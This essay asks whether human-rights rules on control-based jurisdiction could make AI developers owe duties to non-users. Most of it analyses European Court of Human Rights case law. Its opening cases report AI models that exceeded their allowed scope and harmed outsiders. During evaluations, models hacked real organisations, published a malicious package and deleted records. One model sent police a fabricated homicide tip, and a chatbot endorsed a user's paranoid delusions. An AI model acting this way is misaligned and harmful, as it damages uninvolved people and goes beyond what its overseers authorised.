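# Control-based duties of AI developers to people who do not use their systems

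## The question, the people it concerns and three cases

Control-based duties are duties that one party owes to another because of the power it holds over them. Most duties arise in other ways. A landlord owes a tenant repairs because they signed a lease, and a government owes its citizens many things because they are its citizens. The best-developed example of control-based duties is in international human rights law. Courts have held that a state can owe duties to foreigners outside its borders when it has enough control over them, for instance because its soldiers have detained them. The question is whether similar reasoning should apply to companies that build artificial intelligence, whose systems now affect people who never signed up for them and often do not know that a machine was involved.

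### Duties that follow control

The drafters of the post-war human rights treaties were mostly thinking of a state's own territory. An early draft of the European Convention on Human Rights covered people residing in the signatories' territories. The drafters widened the phrase to include people who were present but not resident, and the states that signed in 1950 promised to secure the listed rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction". In ordinary legal usage, jurisdiction means the authority of a court or government to decide a matter, but human rights lawyers use the word for the relation between a state and a person that must exist before the state owes that person treaty rights. The Convention does not define that relation, and there was little need for a definition for people inside a state's own territory.

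The gap mattered once states acted abroad, occupying land and holding prisoners there. If treaty duties stopped at the border, a government could do to a prisoner in a foreign cell what it could not lawfully do at home. Courts came to consider whom the state in fact had in its power, and developed two extraterritorial tests, which apply to people outside a state's own territory. A state has control over an area when it in fact holds foreign territory, and control over a person when its agents have authority and control over an individual abroad. Some treaty bodies and scholars favour a wider test, control over interests, which is met whenever a state can decide whether a person abroad enjoys a right. Under this test, which lawyers still dispute, a government could owe duties to someone its officials have never met. These tests all rest on what can be called the control principle, that having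 a certain kind of power over a person creates duties to that person.

### Non-users, developers and deployers

A non-user is someone affected by an AI system who has no account, contract or conversation with it. For decades, software has affected people who don't use it, but AI agents make this more common and leave non-users more exposed. An AI agent takes actions in the world, such as sending messages, running code, buying things or filing reports, rather than only answering questions. A chatbot affects non-users mainly through its user, whereas an agent can affect them directly.

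The agent usually involves two parties. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model, and the deployer is the person or business that puts it to a particular use. If a hotel chain handles its bookings with an agent that runs on Claude, the hotel chain is the deployer and Anthropic is the developer. One company can be both. American law has not settled who should answer for the agent's conduct. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts find it unclear whether the developer or the deployer is to blame. One Senate bill would apply to both operators and developers, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

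Most of that American debate is about liability rather than duty. A duty is a requirement to do something, such as fencing off a building site, or to refrain from doing something. Liability is the obligation to pay, or to take punishment, once harm has happened. Each can exist without the other. Under strict liability, which a draft bill in the House of Representatives would apply to AI developers, a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care and so broke no duty of care. A builder who leaves the site unfenced has failed in a duty even if no child ever wanders in and nobody has a loss to sue over.

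US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety comes from making sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that existing rules ensure this. In remarks that Stanciuc relays, he warned that if an agent did something for which a person would be prosecuted, current law might not be able to hold anyone responsible. If the control principle holds for developers, it settles what duties they owe to non-users, both before and after something goes wrong, but leaves open who must pay compensation.

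### Case A: models inside other people's systems

In a common cybersecurity test, evaluators ask a model to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. During 2026, several such tests reached real networks. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked another company. In response, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. On July 30, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had found three cases of unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

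In September, Anthropic published a fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million logs of what its models had written and done found nothing else as severe. One outside partner had built all four tests. The prompts included a statement that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is standard in tests of this sort, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic ships with its released models.

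The effects on outsiders varied. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then entered a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model entered the accounts of unrelated third parties and stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

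The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted is a non-user, as are the people whose data the model copied, who are one step further removed. Some of these people may well have had Claude accounts, but those accounts had nothing to do with how they were harmed.

Anthropic had considerable control over the test environments, but its control over the models' behaviour was less consistent. The company believes the incidents would not have occurred had the test environments been offline as intended. It also found that the hacking filters on a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it announced in July. At that time, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to operational failure because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and conceded that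 it should not have made such strong claims. When its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the log with clearer signs that the outside systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and a search through the training data found no single root cause. These are Anthropic's own findings. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate the same incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

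In a related incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran the test instead of the developer. It gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the hacking safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because Anthropic had trained the model and the institute had chosen the conditions, the developer's share of the control is harder to determine than in the four incidents from Anthropic's own tests.

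### Case B: a false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, included a police form for tips from the public, which the model filled in and submitted. The tip read in part, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a short news report that quotes the company's disclosure, adds that Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

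Nobody noticed the tip for weeks. The tip site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives October 7 as the date Anthropic told them, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip and nine days after the company found it.

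The public disclosure came on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other misbehaviour, such as working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency. The company judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

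That judgement looks right about the tip's actual consequences, but those depended on a spam filter. Had the filter let the message through, detectives might have looked for a witness who did not exist, and a grieving family might have heard that there was a new lead. The Philadelphia police did not complain of any loss. They called the delay "unacceptable" and said technology companies must take the steps necessary to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Both complaints are about what Anthropic should have done, so case B is a fairly clear example of a possible duty with almost no liability attached.

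### Case C: the death of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, and then himself in the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that he had spent months in long conversations with ChatGPT and had posted videos of many of them online. His mental health had been poor for years, and he had come to believe that people around him, including his mother, were plotting against him. The chatbot's replies repeatedly supported this belief. When he wrote that she and a friend had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car, ChatGPT's reply endorsed the story.

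Adams had no part in those conversations. Her estate has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, a suit that the section on negligence law takes up.

A human being killed Adams, and no AI agent acted on her directly. OpenAI had at most leverage, the ability to change the conduct of someone else who is causing harm. It could have trained ChatGPT to answer differently or ended the conversations, but nobody can say whether either step would have saved her. Her case involves by far the gravest harm of the three, and it is also the one in which the developer's power over the victim is hardest to describe.

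### The argument

The case for extending the control principle to AI developers has four premises.

1. A certain kind of power over a person creates duties to that person.
2. The power does this, not the fact that its holder is a state.
3. Developers hold that kind of power over some non-users.
4. The resulting duty adds something that existing duties lack.

If all four are true, developers owe some non-users duties that no other body of law already supplies.

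The next three sections are about premise 1. "When a state's physical control brings people abroad under its protection" covers occupation and custody, where courts have most readily accepted the link between power and duty. "Whether influence over someone's interests is enough" covers the wider test, which matters a great deal here because no AI company holds territory or prisoners. Even a settled line of judgments would show only that courts make the link, so "Why control would create duties" is about what the reason for it might be.

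"Whether the principle applies to companies" tests premise 2. Human rights treaties bind states, which differ from companies in more than size because they make law and claim a right to be obeyed. If the duties come from those features, power alone would not give Anthropic or OpenAI the same duties.

"What AI developers control" deals with premise 3, where two meanings of "control" are easily confused. International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction from attribution, which is the question of whose act something was. A company can have enough control over its model for the model's acts to count as its own, and still have very little control over the person affected. In case A, it is easy to treat the deletion of records as Anthropic's doing. It is much less obvious that Anthropic, which did not know the people in those records existed, had power over them in anything like the way a soldier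 has power over a prisoner. The argument needs the power in premise 3 to be the same kind as the power in premise 1, and a developer's control over its own software does not establish that by itself.

Premise 4 fails if ordinary law already gives non-users as much protection as the control principle would. "Negligence law and people outside the contract" examines how far someone in Adams's position is protected by the existing duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming particular people. "Platform duties of care compared with the control principle" examines how far regulators' proposals for social media companies would protect that person. "What a duty to non-users would require" sets out what developers would have to do differently, since a duty that didn't change their conduct would also add nothing. The final section, "What the comparison supports", weighs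 the four premises together.

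## When a state's physical control brings people abroad under its protection

The judgments that connect control with duty mostly interpret Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights, in which states promise to secure rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. People who think a state has broken that promise can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. According to the *Guide on Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a digest of case law that the Court's staff maintain, the judges must find that the victim was within the state's jurisdiction before they can hold the state responsible, and they can raise the matter themselves if the government does not. If the victim was outside the state's jurisdiction, the complaint fails, and the Court does not decide whether a killing or imprisonment was lawful.

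A committee of government experts replaced "residing in their territories" with "within their jurisdiction" in Article 1 of the Convention, and the Council of Europe's Consultative Assembly adopted the new wording on 25 August 1950 without further discussion. The change later made it easier to apply the Convention abroad, but the experts were thinking only of non-residents within a state's own territory. In *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others* (2001), a case about a NATO air strike, the European Court of Human Rights read the drafting history as confirming that jurisdiction is essentially territorial and that a state has it abroad only in exceptional cases. Organisations that intervened in *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011) argued that the drafters were writing just after armies had committed appalling abuses in occupied Europe, and could not have meant to bind states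 only at home. The Court has kept the territorial starting point but has added exceptions, the most important being control over an area and control over a person.

### Control over an area

Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, owned land in northern Cyprus that Turkish troops stopped her from reaching. Turkey had invaded in 1974, and a local administration, the "Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus", had run the area since 1983. Turkey argued that this administration was autonomous and that it, not Turkey, was responsible for what happened there. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995), the Court held that when a state gains effective control of foreign territory through military action, lawful or unlawful, it must secure the Convention's rights there, whether it governs through its own soldiers or through a subordinate local administration. The Court held that this obligation "derives from the fact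 of such control", which is as plain a statement of premise 1 as the case law contains, and it repeated those words in *Al-Skeini*.

Whether a state has effective control is a question of fact. The judges look mainly at the strength of its military presence, and in Loizidou's case the large number of Turkish troops in northern Cyprus was enough to establish control. They also consider how much influence the state gains by giving the local administration arms, money and political backing.

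Such support was central to *Chiragov and Others v. Armenia* (2015). The applicants had fled the Azerbaijani district of Lachin in 1992 and could not return because the unrecognised "Nagorno-Karabakh Republic" (NKR) held the district. Armenia denied controlling the area. The Court found that the NKR survived only through Armenian support and that Armenia therefore had effective control. Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency and so not a neutral source, emphasises the Armenian troops stationed there and the large share of Armenia's state budget that went to the territory.

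Control of this kind can be brief. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* that Russia controlled every part of Ukraine that its army captured after 24 February 2022 for as long as its troops stayed there, including places that Ukraine later retook. While control lasts, the state owes the people in the area every right in the Convention. Russia was therefore responsible for what it did to schools and churches in the occupied territory as well as for killings.

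Governments resist findings of effective control because so much follows from them. In *Al-Skeini*, a case about Iraqis who died during the British occupation of Basra, the United Kingdom pointed out that it had 8,119 troops in two provinces with 2.76 million people. The families replied that if troop numbers decided the question, a state could avoid its duties by invading with too few soldiers. The disorder that harmed people would then be evidence that the state owed them nothing. The Court did not rule on whether Britain had effective control of the area, and instead considered what authority British soldiers had over the people who died.

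### Control over a person

Prisoners are the clearest example of people a state can control without controlling the surrounding territory. In *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. the United Kingdom* (2009), two Iraqis in British-run military prisons in Iraq came within British jurisdiction because Britain had total and exclusive control over the prisons and the people inside them.

Britain favoured a narrow explanation of such cases. It compared a military prison to an embassy, and its lawyers told the Court in *Al-Skeini* that a detainee in a British army vehicle would remain outside British jurisdiction until the vehicle passed the prison's perimeter. The Court held that the decisive factor was "the exercise of physical power and control over the person in question", and rejected the idea that jurisdiction came only from control over buildings, aircraft or ships. On that view, the Kurdish militant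 leader Abdullah Öcalan came within Turkish jurisdiction as soon as Kenyan officials handed him over to Turkish officials at Nairobi airport in 1999.

At sea, agents can control people by controlling the ship. In 2002, French forces intercepted the *Winner*, a cargo ship they suspected of carrying drugs, in international waters. In *Medvedyev and Others v. France* (2010), the Court held that the crew had been under France's full and exclusive control from that moment. *Hirsi Jamaa and Others v. Italy* (2012) involved less coercion. Italian vessels stopped migrants who had set out from Libya, took them aboard military ships and returned them to Tripoli. Italy argued that this was a rescue and that it had not had full control over the migrants. The Court disagreed, because everything had happened on Italian military ships with Italian military crews.

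Contact is weaker when soldiers shoot someone they have not detained. After clashes in the Cyprus buffer zone in 1996, the Court found that Turkey had jurisdiction over protesters whom its side had beaten or shot, including a woman who was shot while standing outside the zone. It treated the beatings and shootings as isolated, specific acts with "an element of proximity".

Most of the victims in *Al-Skeini* were also shot dead while not in anyone's custody. The Court found that they were within British jurisdiction because Britain, as an occupying power, had taken on responsibility for security in south-east Iraq and its soldiers were carrying out security operations at the time. In *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014), it reached the same result for a man shot dead at an Iraqi checkpoint under Dutch command, although the Netherlands was not an occupying power. In both cases, the Court relied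 on the shooting and on the state having taken on responsibility for security where it happened.

Russia had no such role in London in November 2006, when two men put radioactive polonium in a teapot in a hotel bar. Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer who had become a critic of the Kremlin, drank tea from it and died three weeks later. In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), the Court found that the two men were acting as Russian agents. It held that they had physical control over Litvinenko because they knew the poison would kill him and he could do nothing to escape. In its 2025 judgment on Ukraine, the Court described this as power over the victim's life in "a situation of proximate targeting".

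*Carter* stretches the idea of control a long way. A jailer has power over a prisoner before doing him any harm, so it makes sense to say that this power creates a duty not to abuse it. The men who poisoned Litvinenko had no power over him apart from their ability to poison him, and they gained that power by carrying out the attack. If poisoning a man is a way of controlling him, firing a missile at him would seem to be one too. The Human Rights Law Centre, which intervened in the Ukraine case, made this argument to the European Court of Human Rights, proposing that a state exercises control over anyone its agents kill, whether with a knife or an artillery shell.

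### Bombs and the "context of chaos"

On 23 April 1999 a NATO missile hit the headquarters of the Serbian broadcaster RTS in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. The applicants in *Banković*, most of them relatives of the dead, argued that a state's duties abroad should be in proportion to its control, so that a state that controlled only whether a bomb fell would have duties only in relation to the bombing.

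The governments called this a "cause-and-effect" notion of jurisdiction, and the Court agreed. On the applicants' view, anyone in the world harmed by a state's act would be within its jurisdiction, and the limiting words in Article 1 would have no purpose. The judges thought the applicants confused being within a state's jurisdiction with being the victim of a violation. They also held that the duty to secure the Convention's rights could not be "divided and tailored" to fit a particular act abroad. Yugoslavia also had not joined the Convention, which the Court described as a mainly regional treaty.

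The refusal to divide rights had some logic. If a state with jurisdiction must secure every right, including fair trials and free elections, then it can have jurisdiction only where it governs, and bombing a place does not amount to governing it. But the rule worked badly for prisoners, because a British guard in Iraq could refrain from torturing a detainee even though he had no power to hold an election there.

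Ten years after *Banković*, the Court changed its position in *Al-Skeini*. It held that when a state's agents control an individual abroad, the state must secure the rights "relevant to the situation of that individual". In this sense, Convention rights can be "divided and tailored". The judges cited the earlier passage from *Banković* for comparison, without saying that *Banković* was wrong. Where a state controls an area, it must still secure the full list of rights.

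Under *Al-Skeini*, a state's duty extends only as far as its power. An all-or-nothing rule would defeat the analogy with AI developers, because no company could secure every human right of everyone its models affect. If a company had the relevant kind of power over somebody's personal data, for example, it would owe that person duties about the data but would not have to guarantee them a fair trial.

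In *Al-Skeini*, the Court did not answer the objection to cause-and-effect jurisdiction. It raised that objection again in 2024 in *Duarte Agostinho*, a climate change case, against jurisdiction based on control over interests. *Al-Skeini* also left open what a state owes to people it shells from a distance. That question arose again from the war of August 2008, when Russia and Georgia fought for five days over South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia.

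In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the Court held that Russia had no jurisdiction over the people its bombing and shelling harmed during the five days of fighting. It reasoned that when enemy forces are fighting to establish control over an area "in a context of chaos", neither side controls the area, and the fighting also rules out control over individuals. The judges added that member states would have to provide the legal basis if they wanted the Court to assess acts of war abroad.

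The exclusion applied only to combat itself, not to everything that happened during it. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Malachini and Others v. Russia* (2026), the judges confirmed that Georgian soldiers whom Russia's allies captured and tortured in those five days were within Russian jurisdiction. They also recalled that one reason for treating shelling differently was practical, since both armies had bombarded the same territory at the same time and particular injuries could not be traced to either side. The Human Rights Law Centre accepted that war can make facts hard to establish, but said this was no reason to deny jurisdiction when good evidence existed.

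When the Court held a hearing on Ukraine on 26 January 2022, the parties argued within the terms of the Georgian judgment. Less than a month later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion. In July 2025 the Court reached the opposite conclusion to the Georgian judgment on shelling. It held that people affected by Russia's attacks anywhere in Ukraine were within Russia's jurisdiction from 2014 until 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention.

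The judges explained the difference mainly by the planning behind the attacks. They found that Russian officers had held command posts among the separatists in eastern Ukraine from the outset, that Russia had given strategic orders, and that it had sent artillery when the separatists were losing ground in the summer of 2014. They saw the 2022 invasion as continuing and escalating the same strategy, which aimed to annex part of Ukraine and subjugate the rest. They found that Russia had intended the attacks to give it power over places and people in Ukraine, and that the attacks had achieved this, although the power was less than effective control. The judges described such a campaign as "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". They held that by planning and carrying out the attacks, Russia had assumed "a degree of responsibility" for the individuals affected.

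For this last step the Court referred back to its account of Basra and the Dutch checkpoint, where states had also taken on some authority without fully controlling the territory. It also called the invasion a "watershed moment" for the Convention, after which the Court had to "reflect anew" on its own role.

The reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Georgian judgment. In 2021, the Court took the fighting for control as a sign that neither army had it, but in 2025 it counted Russia's attempt to gain control as part of the reason for finding that Russia had some. Russia had no more control over a civilian under fire in Mariupol than over one under fire in the Georgian town of Gori. The comparison with Basra is also strained, since Britain was already exercising public powers there, while Russia was still trying to acquire them in much of Ukraine. The Ukrainian case differed in the scale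 of the campaign, the evidence of planning and the gravity of the attack on the European order. These are good reasons for wanting to hold Russia responsible, but they are weak evidence of how much control it had over each victim.

The Court did not adopt the Human Rights Law Centre's rule that killing someone is itself an exercise of control, which would have avoided the difficulty. It has since confined the ruling to Ukraine. Stan Storimans, a Dutch photojournalist, died on 12 August 2008 when a missile that apparently carried cluster munitions hit the main square in Gori. The Dutch government argued that there had been no chaos where the missile was launched or where it landed, and witnesses had seen no soldiers in the square. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), the judges said that their conclusions about Ukraine rested on evidence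 from "a distinct armed conflict". They kept to the 2021 rule but found that Russia had violated its duty to investigate the death.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of V.T. and Others v. Azerbaijan* (2026) shows how different kinds of contact can lead to different results within one short war. In April 2016 Azerbaijan fought Armenian and NKR forces for four days. The Court had already held that neither Azerbaijan nor Armenia had jurisdiction over the people hit by its own heavy night-time shelling, and it saw no reason in the Ukraine judgment to depart from that. The new case concerned H.T., a major in the NKR army. On 2 April, Azerbaijani soldiers ambushed the truck in which he was delivering ammunition near the village of Talish. He texted another soldier, "They shot me". Forensic evidence showed that his wounds left him unable to walk and that he lived for between half an hour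 and two hours. Azerbaijani soldiers then cut off his hands and beheaded him.

Azerbaijan said that its troops had not been at the scene, but its own defence ministry had announced at the time that they had cleared the heights around Talish. The Court found that H.T.'s injury, capture and killing "clearly demonstrate control over or proximity to" him. This finding about one helpless man brought him within Azerbaijan's jurisdiction, regardless of who held the ground. The Court also found that Azerbaijan had tortured and unlawfully killed him.

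According to Faktor.az's *Azerbaijan criticizes ECHR ruling*, Azerbaijan's representative, Chingiz Asgarov, said the ruling contradicted *Chiragov*, in which the Court found in 2015 that Armenia controlled the occupied territories. The text of the ruling gives his objection some support. The Court wrote in one paragraph that the area around Talish was under Armenia's effective control at the relevant time, and three paragraphs later that there was no sign of effective control by either state on the day of the ambush. The most natural way to reconcile the two statements is that Armenia's control lapsed when the fighting began, as the reasoning in the Georgian case would suggest. If so, people in an occupied area can lose the protection of the area test during a battle, when they are in most danger.

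### Whose act it was

Even when a victim is within a state's jurisdiction, the state is responsible only if the harmful act is its own. The European Court of Human Rights treats jurisdiction and attribution as separate requirements, and either can be met without the other. It follows from *Banković* that a state's own act can harm someone outside its jurisdiction.

Attributing harm to a state is easy when its own soldiers did it, but harder when the people responsible belonged to a militia that the state supported. In the Ukraine case, the Court held that Russia was responsible from 11 May 2014 for what the armed separatists of the Donetsk and Luhansk "People's Republics" did. It found that the separatists had depended completely on Russia's military, political and economic support and were "a mere instrument of that State". The Court therefore treated them as *de facto* organs of Russia,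 a category in the international rules on state responsibility for bodies that belong to a state in practice though not on paper. Otherwise, it said, states could avoid their obligations by acting through entities whose independence was fictitious.

A finding of this kind covers everything the group does for the state, so nobody has to prove that the state ordered a particular act. In *Malachini*, South Ossetian fighters captured a group of Georgian soldiers in and around Tskhinvali in August 2008. At least two of the captives were executed, and a third was last seen alive in a video of men beating and threatening him. Russian servicemen took part in some of the beatings and interrogations, but the evidence did not clearly show that they took part in every killing. The Court found that Russia had effective control over the part of Tskhinvali where the men were held, even though fighting continued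 elsewhere. Russia was therefore responsible for what the South Ossetian forces did to them, without proof of "detailed control" over each act.

The Georgian Young Lawyers' Association, which represented the applicants, regards the case as a major precedent, according to 1TV's *GYLA ECHR decision sets major precedent*. The case matters mostly for its finding about territory. In 2021 the Court had accepted that prisoners from the five-day war were within Russian jurisdiction, but had said that a state generally does not have effective control over an area during such fighting.

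*Malachini* also shows why jurisdiction and attribution are easy to confuse. The Court relied on Russia's support for South Ossetia to show that Russia controlled the territory, then treated that control as enough to make Russia answerable for the local forces. In the Ukraine judgment, it considered attribution separately and based it on the separatists' dependence on Russia. Under either approach, a state cannot avoid responsibility for a subordinate's acts by saying that it never ordered them. Similar reasoning would make it hard for Anthropic to deny responsibility for the false homicide tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police, even though nobody at the company had asked for it. But that reasoning would not show that Anthropic had any power over the police or the victim's family.

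In one of the *Al-Skeini* deaths, by contrast, the Court could establish jurisdiction but not which side had killed the victim. The wife of one applicant was shot in Basra in November 2003, during an exchange of fire between a British patrol and unidentified gunmen. The Court held that she was within British jurisdiction because she died during a British security operation and the patrol had joined in the shooting. Her family complained about the lack of a proper investigation, and Britain could owe them one whether or not a British soldier had killed her.

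## Whether influence over someone's interests is enough

Non-users gain very little from the tests of physical control, so the control principle can help them only through the wider test of control over interests. Human rights bodies disagree about that test, mostly in cases about surveillance, pollution and migration. Two UN committees and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have accepted versions of it. The European Court of Human Rights has rejected it, although some of its judgments come close to accepting it.

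### What the test requires

Under the control-over-interests test, a state that can decide whether a person abroad enjoys a right has jurisdiction over that person, but only for that right. Suppose a state runs a dam upstream of a foreign village. It has no soldiers in the village and cannot arrest anyone there, so it controls neither the area nor the people, but its engineers could drown the villagers by opening the gates. Under this wider test, the villagers are within the state's jurisdiction for their right to life but not for their right to free elections, because the dam gives the state no power over how they vote.

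Opponents often describe this as jurisdiction by cause and effect, but causing a harm is different from controlling whether it happens. If a central bank raises interest rates and a foreign factory closes as a result, a worker who loses his job may fall ill and die. The bank's decision is among the causes of his death, but nobody at the bank was in a position to decide whether he lived. The dam engineers are in that position, and they know it before they operate the gates. Supporters of the test usually capture the difference by requiring that the effects abroad be direct and foreseeable. That still leaves many hard cases, and Zwanenburg's (2025) survey of the field, *(Extra)territorial obligations of states*, concludes that the exact limits of the test remain to be defined.

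### The bodies that accept it

The best-known statement of the test comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Paragraph 63 of the committee's General Comment 36 (2018), on the right to life, defines the people subject to a state's jurisdiction as those "over whose enjoyment of the right to life it exercises power or effective control". They include people outside any territory the state controls, if its military or other activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The committee had previously written of power over the person. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that the new wording refers to power over the person's enjoyment of the right, and calls this arguably an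 expansion.

Yuval Shany, an Israeli law professor, presented the wording to his colleagues as rapporteur, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's minutes. He had defended the idea in a 2013 article, *Taking Universality Seriously*. He argued that if everyone has human rights, a state's duties should follow its power to affect people, and that borders are a poor guide to that power. He accepted that a state cannot owe protection to everyone it might conceivably help, so he limited jurisdiction to cases where the state's potential impact is direct, significant and foreseeable, or where it has a special legal relationship with the person.

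General comments do not bind states, although lawyers widely treat them as authoritative. Israel and the United States maintain that the Covenant applies only on a state's own territory, so they reject the older tests as well as this one.

The UN Human Rights Committee has applied paragraph 63 to a shipwreck. In October 2013 a boat carrying several hundred people from Libya sank in the Mediterranean, and more than 200 of them died. Passengers had telephoned Italy's rescue centre, which referred them to Malta, although an Italian navy ship was nearby. The committee found, by a majority, that the passengers were within Italy's jurisdiction because the calls, the position of the ship and Italy's duties under the law of the sea had together made them dependent on Italy. The case concerned an omission, and Italy had not put the passengers in danger. But the link was narrow, between particular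 people in distress and the officials who had answered their calls.

Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, what states must do to prevent environmental damage that threatens life and health. In its 2017 advisory opinion, OC-23/17, the Court held that victims of cross-border damage are within the jurisdiction of the state where the damage began if that state has effective control over the activities that caused it and there is a causal link between those activities and the infringement of the victims' rights. The Court reasoned that this state is the one in a position to prevent the harm.

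In this version the state must control the source of the harm. A government that licenses a smelter may know nothing about the fishermen downstream, but it can close the smelter. This condition is much easier to meet than control over the fishermen themselves. It also bears directly on premise 3, since a developer's strongest claim to control is over its own model. If control over the source is enough, the difference between controlling a model and controlling the people it affects matters far less.

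The Inter-American Court of Human Rights says that jurisdiction abroad is exceptional and that judges should construe it restrictively. The harm must be significant, which the Court took to mean more than detectable but not necessarily serious, and it must be measurable by objective standards. *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR* describes the Court as the first human rights court to base jurisdiction on control over domestic activities with effects abroad, and criticises it for not giving a comprehensive account of the limits of that jurisdiction.

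*Sacchi v. Argentina* strained those limits in 2021. Sixteen children from several countries had complained to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child that Argentina was doing too little about climate change, and had made the same complaint against four other states in parallel cases. Some had asthma worsened by wildfire smoke, some had caught malaria or dengue, and some lived on islands that rising seas may make uninhabitable.

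The committee adopted the Inter-American test. It found that Argentina had effective control over its emissions because it could regulate the activities that produced them. The harm was foreseeable because Argentina had known of the danger for decades and had signed climate treaties in 1992 and 2016. The emissions contributed to climate change, and the children had shown, at least on a first look, that they had personally suffered real and significant harm. The committee rejected the argument that Argentina was not responsible because many countries had caused the problem. It found jurisdiction but dismissed the complaint because the children had not first tried the Argentine courts.

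Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer whose 2011 book *Extraterritorial Application of Human Rights Treaties* is a standard work, supports a wide reach by a different argument. He separates a state's duty to refrain from violating rights from its duty to protect people against others. Protecting people requires police, courts and laws, so he would impose that duty only where a state controls territory. Refraining requires only control over the state's own agents, which a state always has or ought to have. On his view, a state must therefore refrain from killing or spying on people abroad whether or not it has any control over them.

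### The European refusals

In 2016 a Syrian couple from Aleppo and their two children applied at the Belgian embassy in Beirut for visas to travel to Belgium and claim asylum. Belgium refused. In *M.N. and Others v. Belgium* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that the family had never been within Belgian jurisdiction, because they had gone to the embassy by choice, could leave freely, and were not under the control of its staff. Belgium controlled whether they got visas, and the family said their safety depended on that, but the Court held that a state's decision that affects a person abroad does not by itself bring that person within the state's jurisdiction.

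The Court applied the same rule to a state's own citizens in *H.F. and Others v. France* (2022). After the Islamic State collapsed, Kurdish authorities held French women and their young children in camps in north-eastern Syria, and France declined to bring them home. The women's parents argued that only France could help, that it had already repatriated others, and that the Kurdish authorities were willing to hand the women and children over. The Court accepted much of this but still found that France had no jurisdiction over the ill-treatment in the camps, because its capacity to act did not amount to control.

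The Court reached a different answer on the right of citizens to enter their own country. Nationality alone did not create jurisdiction, but the families had repeatedly asked for help, the threat to life was immediate and the detainees could not reach any border without French assistance. These "special features" created jurisdiction for that one right, and the Court found that France had violated it because its refusals lacked safeguards against arbitrariness. The Court denied using a new test, but it found jurisdiction over the right that France controlled most directly.

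Grandparents of French children in the same region had taken a similar complaint, *L.H. v. France*, to the Committee on the Rights of the Child. The committee found that France had jurisdiction over the children because it had the power to protect them by bringing them home. Ann Skelton, a law professor who has chaired the committee, discusses the case as an example of how far the committee has stretched territorial boundaries. The two bodies thus disagreed, on nearly the same facts, about whether the power to rescue was enough to establish jurisdiction.

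The European Court of Human Rights explained its position most fully in a climate case, *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Six young people in Portugal sued their own country and more than thirty others, arguing that jurisdiction should depend on whether a state had control over their interests under the Convention. The Court held that jurisdiction abroad "requires control over the person himself or herself", with one exception for deliberate killings by state agents, which covers *Carter*. This ended the claims against every state except Portugal. Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) records that in two Italian cases the following year, the Court again refused to treat control over interests as enough.

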